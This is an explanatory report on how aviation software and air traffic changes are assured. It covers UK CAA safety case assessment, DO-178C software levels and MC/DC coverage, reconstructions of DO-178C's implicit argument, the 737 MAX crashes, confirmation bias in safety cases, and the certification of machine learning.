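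For high confidence, the provider should combine testing, field service records and analysis, and make pessimistic assumptions where uncertainty remains. People independent of the designers should write the test specifications and run the tests. They must validate their tools and show that the tests represent the demands of real service. A new display has no service history of its own, so the provider would need records from another centre.

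Medium confidence requires at least two forms of evidence, and low confidence may need only one. For low confidence, the provider can test a sample of the relevant behaviour and doesn't have to supply backing evidence for the tests. At both levels, remaining assumptions may be optimistic. The lower requirements save effort, but an optimistic estimate early in the process can lower the standard of evidence later. If the team had put the collision rate at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ without the check, medium confidence would have been enough.

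### What the safety case must admit

The UK Civil Aviation Authority recommends that a safety case include a section on limitations and shortcomings. The provider lists known deficiencies, requirements it has failed to prove or proved only in part, and assumptions without enough support. The section should also include counter-evidence, such as a trial in which the position check missed two errors in ten. If further validation is already planned, the provider can record the gap in the main argument instead.

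The conclusion then states which shortcomings the provider will accept and what it will do about the others. Some assumptions can be tested only in operation, and the provider may need extra safeguards until it has checked them. If traffic grows after approval, the provider may have to revisit assumptions that were correct at the time. The Authority points out that a safety case is likely to become evidence in any legal action over unsafe operations, which gives providers another reason to record their doubts accurately.

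### How assessors judge the safety case

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Change management and change notification process* requires a provider to send the Authority a notification form at least 30 days before a change. Changes to the functional system need prior approval, and the Authority may review them. The Authority reissued the form twice in 2025. The *Publication of Change Notification Form SRG1430 Issue 11* (2025) drew attention to new guidance that notifications should cover the transition and any equipment outages. Issue 12 clarified which changes affect aeronautical information services.

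For the review itself, the UK Civil Aviation Authority published *Assessment of Change Safety Cases*, or CAP 1801, whose second edition dates from 2021. It is over 200 pages long and suits safety cases of any structure. The assessment has six phases:

1. The assessor finds out what will change and whether the safety case covers enough of the system to be worth assessing.
2. The assessor identifies the risks that determine how much to examine. For the lowest-risk changes, the work in phase 1 may be sufficient.
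3. The assessor examines material that applies throughout the change.
4. The assessor judges whether the provider can and will carry out the change as planned.
5. For each stage of the transition, the assessor examines the scope, safety criteria, requirements, predicted safety and supporting evidence, along with the safety of the work needed to make the change.
6. The assessor reports the findings.

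Phase 4 concerns safety as well as project management. If the provider plans to replace all the screens in one night and the work takes three, controllers will spend two days with a mixture of old and new screens. The safety case might contain no argument that this mixture is safe.

Before accepting a safety case, the regulator must be satisfied that it covers the complete change and specifies the service and its parts well enough for someone to design a safe change. The case must also have valid safety criteria and show that the service meets all of them at every stage. The assessor records each concern as a comment or a deficiency. A deficiency is a concern that would make the safety case unacceptable if the provider didn't resolve it, and significant deficiencies are grounds for rejection. For the display, a mislabelled diagram would probably be a comment, while failing to assess a night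 of mixed screens could be a deficiency.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority considers a complete assessment of a safety case impractical, so assessors concentrate on areas where the change is dangerous or the safety case is likely to contain errors. Approval therefore doesn't mean that an assessor has examined every claim. The Authority acknowledges that it is "not yet sufficiently understood" how to vary the depth of an assessment according to risk, so CAP 1801 outlines methods without defining them formally.

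Most of the suggested checks are what the Authority calls "syntactic", meaning that they establish whether the necessary parts of the safety case are correct and fit together. An assessor also needs to know the subject well enough to doubt, for instance, that only one position error in 400,000 would cause a collision at this particular centre.

### Extra rules for software

Software requirements receive extra scrutiny under SW 01, a section of CAP 670, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019). The UK Civil Aviation Authority made SW 01 mandatory in December 2002. Its main objective is to reduce the risks of using software in a safety-related air traffic system to a tolerable level. The provider needs arguments and evidence for five things:

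- The software safety requirements state what is necessary and sufficient for tolerable safety.
- The software satisfies those requirements.
- Each requirement is traceable to the level of design at which the provider shows that the software satisfies it.
- Other software does not interfere with the safety functions. On the new display, a fault in the weather overlay must not move aircraft symbols.
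- All the evidence relates to a known version of the software and known configuration data.

These objectives are mandatory, but the detailed advice on meeting them is only guidance. The guidance sets five assurance evidence levels, which become more demanding as the safety requirement becomes more critical. At level 1, the provider looks for dangerous failures in the software requirements. From level 2 it also examines the internal design, and from level 4 the source code. If tests, analysis or service records fail to show that the software meets a safety requirement, the provider should treat this as evidence that the software is not safe to use, unless the provider can justify using the software anyway.

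The UK Civil Aviation Authority does not prescribe how to produce the evidence. It accepts that a standard such as DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, may be an effective source, but the provider still has to argue that the evidence shows the five objectives are met.

### Current status

The UK Civil Aviation Authority still listed the December 2010 version of CAP 760 as current in June 2026, and the warning about the law in that version's foreword was still unresolved. In August 2026 it also listed the June 2021 version of CAP 1801 as current.

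The 2019 version of CAP 670 was still current in December 2026. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) tells providers to read it with its supplementary amendments, five of which were current or forthcoming that month. One 2026 change, the CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026), concerns a transponder code rather than software.

SW 01 is out of date because it explains how to comply with the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 482/2008* (2008), which Regulation 2017/373 repealed. It still matters under British law, because the UK Civil Aviation Authority interprets the Air Navigation Order 2016 as requiring air traffic equipment to meet all relevant parts of CAP 670. But a provider has to work out separately how its argument meets Regulation 2017/373.

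## Certifying airborne software under DO-178C, and whether this is already an assurance case

The maker of software for a civil aircraft shows the aviation authority that it has met the objectives in DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2011. Unlike an air traffic provider under SW 01, it normally writes no argument that its evidence is sufficient. The RTCA and EUROCAE committee gave few reasons for believing that software which meets the objectives is safe enough to fly. Researchers have since tried to reconstruct those reasons as an assurance case, which is like a safety case but can concern any property, such as correctness or security.

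### From aircraft hazards to software levels

Authorities approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes how this works in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) establishes which regulations apply, and the manufacturer proposes how it will comply. The manufacturer then works out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. A function that works wrongly, or operates at the wrong moment, is often more dangerous than one that simply stops. The worst effect to which the software could contribute determines its level:

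| Worst effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | – | D | 26 |
| None | – | E | 0 |

Most of these objective counts come from *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2013), by Holloway, an engineer at NASA. That paper gives 63 for level C, but *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes seven objectives that level B adds, which leaves 62 for level C. The number more than doubles between levels D and C, mainly because at level C the developer must verify the detailed design and source code as well as the finished program. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independent checks for more of them.

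Rushby gives one explanation of the 10⁻⁹ figure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten ways to cause a catastrophe, there are 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Each condition must occur less than once in 10⁹ flight hours so that no catastrophe is expected in the life of the fleet.

The applicant sets out its approach in a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification and asks the authority to agree to it. It then keeps records that show compliance, such as verification results and data tracing requirements to code and tests. DO-178C describes suitable activities, but the applicant may propose others. Designated Engineering Representatives, whom the FAA approves but manufacturers employ, carry out much of the FAA's oversight. They review the work at several stages of development.

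### Structural coverage from level C to level A

Developers derive their tests from the requirements, then use structural coverage analysis to measure how much of the code those tests exercised. *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (Holloway, 2012) stresses that this analysis is a check on the tests, not another form of testing. Level D does not require it. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program at least once. At level B, every decision must also produce each of its possible outcomes. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

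Suppose a thrust reverser should unlock if the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight and the engines are at idle, or if a mechanic has selected maintenance mode. A single test in which the reverser unlocks could execute every statement. For decision coverage, the developer could add a test in which all three conditions are false. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" between the first two conditions, the program would still pass both tests, but it would unlock the reverser in flight whenever the engines were at idle.

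Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Weight on wheels | Engines at idle | Maintenance mode | Should unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight on the wheels, tests 1 and 3 only in the engines, and tests 3 and 4 only in maintenance mode. The faulty program fails tests 2 and 3. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC may need only eleven tests.

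The committee wanted developers to explore all the logic in level A software, but it considered exhaustive testing impractical. MC/DC was a compromise, drawn from experience on three aircraft programmes that had tested software with a method for testing hardware logic. The published rationale for the lower levels is much thinner, little more than the committee's judgement that statement coverage was satisfactory for level C and decision coverage was sufficient for level B.

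Neither MC/DC nor any other objective measures a failure rate. Rushby calls this a conundrum, since the higher levels exist for functions that must fail less often, yet they only demand more evidence that the software is correct. One answer, from work by Bertolino and Strigini and by Littlewood, is to treat that evidence as grounds for believing that the software contains no faults at all:

P(failure) = P(fault present) × P(failure if a fault is present)

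A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour over the fleet's 10⁷ hours gives about a 1% chance of failure. If the evidence justified 99% confidence that the software had no faults, it would meet this limit even if any fault were certain to cause a failure eventually. This gives a reason to demand correctness, but DO-178C does not state how much confidence meeting its objectives justifies.

### Aircraft products and ground services

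Whether a system is assured by a safety case or by compliance with a standard depends more on whether it is a ground service or an aircraft than on whether it is European or American. The FAA and EASA both recognised DO-178C in 2013, and the UK kept EASA's guidance when it left the EU, so a flight computer has to meet the same objectives in France, the UK and the United States.

The FAA also runs air traffic control in the United States, where it uses its own safety risk management process. A panel describes the system and the proposed change, identifies hazards, analyses and assesses the risks, and decides how to treat them. These steps resemble those in CAP 760. For software in ground systems, RTCA and EUROCAE publish DO-278A, which is very similar to DO-178C.

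The EU has recently begun to regulate ground equipment more like aircraft. Under Delegated Regulation 2023/1768, EASA certifies equipment that supports communication between controllers and pilots or helps controllers separate aircraft. An approved design organisation declares compliance for equipment that provides communication, navigation or surveillance signals. Other equipment needs only a statement of compliance. The controllers' radar display in the earlier examples would probably need a certificate. The certificate covers only the equipment, so the provider must still argue under Regulation 2017/373 that its service will be safe with its particular controllers, procedures and traffic.

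### Rebuilding the argument

In 2012, the FAA and NASA began a project called Explicate '78 to write down the assurance case implicit in DO-178C. An earlier attempt by the MITRE Corporation had turned each chapter of DO-178B into a claim, such as that the developer had carried out the planning process. Holloway and Graydon wanted to recover the standard's reasoning, not just its chapter structure. They kept to the standard's own words where they could, avoided guessing at reasons, and finished the argument before they judged it. They drew it in Goal Structuring Notation, starting with level D because it has the fewest objectives.

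The top claim for level D is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Two claims support it: the high-level requirements were correctly developed from the system requirements given to the software team, and the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Both are necessary because a program could satisfy its high-level requirements and still do the wrong thing if those requirements misrepresented what the aircraft needed.

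The branch on high-level requirements has three supporting claims: the requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and are traceable to the system requirements. Suppose the system must warn the crew within a minute of smoke entering the cargo hold. A high-level requirement might be that the software reads the detector every second and raises the alarm after three positive readings. A reviewer would check that this meets the one-minute limit, that no other requirement suppresses the alarm at the wrong time, and that the requirement can be traced to the system requirement. The evidence for all three claims is in the software verification results.

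This branch has two gaps. DO-178C doesn't define "accurate", so Holloway and Graydon had to assume that the people involved agree on a definition. They also found no explanation of why these three claims are enough. In their diagram, they state only that compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability are sufficient for level D, which restates the standard without justifying it. Level C adds checks that the requirements are verifiable and conform to the developer's standards, and that the algorithms are accurate. Nothing in the standard or its supporting documents shows why level D software doesn't need these checks.

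A separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust the main one. At level D it covers planning, checks on the verification itself, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority. Level A differs from level B only in its confidence argument. The division between main and confidence arguments roughly matches the one between direct and backing evidence. In an early classification of the 71 level A objectives, Holloway expected 21 to appear in the main argument, 36 in the confidence argument and 14 as context. EUROCONTROL's rule that compliance with process standards is backing evidence fits only part of DO-178C, because some objectives concern the product directly.

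Holloway and Graydon asked FAA specialists and others to check the reconstruction, and nobody who saw it at public presentations expressed strong doubts that it represented the standard faithfully. Holloway and Graydon judged the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract, but thought a reviewer would need the records of a real project to assess the supporting arguments properly. They also found that the case depends heavily on the integrity of those records, although DO-178C does not require developers to demonstrate every quality the records should have. For example, no objective specifically requires a developer to show that the software requirements are complete.

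### Whether the committee relied on this argument

DO-178C can be written as an argument, but the committee that wrote it may not have had that argument in mind. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, thought that an underlying argument "surely informed the committee deliberations". Holloway and Graydon give reason to doubt this. The committee had tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less about why, and even less about why each objective was assigned to particular software levels.

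The text also permits more than one reconstruction. Rushby examined the objectives for reviewing high-level requirements and proposed two central claims, that the high-level requirements include everything in the system requirements and that they include nothing else. On this reading, the objective that requirements be verifiable only increases confidence in those two claims. Holloway and Graydon put the same objective in the main argument. Both readings fit the standard's wording, so neither can be confidently attributed to the committee, whose members may well have supported the same objective for different reasons.

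Software makers who want to replace a method need to know its purpose. An applicant may use an alternative that satisfies the intent of an objective, but DO-178C leaves most of these intents unstated. Rushby finds three plausible purposes for MC/DC: it makes testing thorough, it forces developers to write requirements almost as detailed as the code, and it exposes code that no requirement calls for. A new analysis tool might test the logic more thoroughly than MC/DC without providing the other two benefits.

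### Why the guidelines have worked

Holloway pointed out in 2012 that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error, and called the empirical evidence of the standard's success "quite strong". Software had also made flying safer, notably by warning pilots who were about to fly into the ground. Rushby accepted that the practices were effective but wrote that "we do not really know why they are effective".

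Several explanations for the safety record have little to do with the objectives. Investigators study accidents and incidents closely, and the industry acts on what they find. Aircraft designs change slowly, so a standard that takes years to revise can keep up. Few companies make aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. The record is therefore evidence that DO-178C works when experienced manufacturers use it under close supervision. It is weaker evidence that a new company could make a novel aircraft safe by meeting the same 71 objectives.

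In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York compared how a developer could assure the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes with an explicit assurance case and under prescriptive guidelines. They concluded that the approaches complement each other, because even a developer who follows a standard needs an argument to explain how the evidence supports the safety of the particular braking system. The comparison shows what an argument adds to the documentation, but not which approach would leave fewer dangerous faults in the brakes, since nobody built two systems and compared them in service.

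### Correctness and safety

DO-178C mainly addresses whether software meets its requirements, and software that does can still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. In the reconstructed argument, the step from correct software to safe software depends on the assumption that other people have already found the hazards and given the software team all the requirements needed to control them.

DO-178C is meant to be used with ARP 4761, which covers the safety assessment of the aircraft and its systems, and ARP 4754A, which covers the development of those systems, including the requirements allocated to software. When software developers add requirements of their own, they must send them back for safety assessment. Safety engineers also choose the software level. If they wrongly assign level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, its developers can meet every level D objective and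 still miss critical errors.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how much safety depends on the requirements set for software. Two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software appears to have done what its requirements specified. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities, found that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents submitted to the FAA. It also warned that complying with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety. After these crashes, one can claim that software errors have caused no fatal accidents only by excluding errors in the requirements.

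Holloway and Graydon raised a related concern the year before the review was set up. They suggested that it may become impossible to keep safety assessment and software development separate as aircraft functions depend more on software. MCAS does not prove them right, because better safety assessment within the existing arrangement might have caught the problem.

### Confirmation bias

An explicit safety argument might have made the reliance on one sensor easier to see, but it might also have persuaded readers that the sensor was good enough. Leveson (2011) objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that safety cases invite confirmation bias. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A regulator reading the finished case may then adopt its authors' view instead of challenging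 it.

The objection has some support. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), it echoes Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft, which found that the Nimrod's safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the main dangers. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research indicating that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

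Compliance may not avoid confirmation bias. Peter Ladkin, in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes* (2014), asked why the FAA's designated engineers would not suffer from the same bias. They too examine evidence from colleagues who want approval. The 737 MAX review later found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Employer pressure is different from confirmation bias, but both can stop a reviewer from pursuing a doubt.

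Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson singled this out as a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is poor evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil and flying passengers carry different risks however they are regulated. Britain also introduced offshore safety cases in response to the Piper Alpha disaster, so a bad accident record was a reason for adopting them.

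Rushby shares the worry about bias and recommends that reviewers search an argument for "defeaters" (reasons why a step might fail), much as safety engineers search for hazards. He is most concerned that few people will review an argument written for a single system, whereas a whole industry scrutinises a standard. He therefore proposes turning future standards into templates for assurance cases. The industry would examine the general argument, and each developer would adapt it and supply the evidence.

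### Overarching Properties and machine learning

The FAA and NASA have explored a more radical change, to which Explicate '78 contributed. Instead of meeting dozens of objectives, an applicant could show that its system has three Overarching Properties. "Intent" means that the defined behaviour is what the aircraft needs. "Correctness" means that the system implements that behaviour in foreseeable conditions. "Innocuity" means that anything else in the system has no unacceptable effect on safety. An applicant could choose its own methods but would have to argue that they establish the properties. DO-178C leaves the question of whether the requirements are right to other documents, but here the applicant would address it in the same argument as correctness. For MCAS, that question would have come under "intent". Reviewers would also have to judge more arguments that are unfamiliar to them,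 where Rushby expects bias to do most harm.

The existing objectives are harder to apply to machine learning. A neural network that recognises runways in camera images stores what it learns from examples as millions of numbers. The program that runs the network does nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image, so testing it on a few images might achieve full structural coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network handles fog or snow. An engineer also cannot trace an individual number to a requirement, as one can with a line of ordinary code. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed guidance on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, covering the data and the learning process as well as the finished system. SAE and EUROCAE have also worked on a separate joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324.
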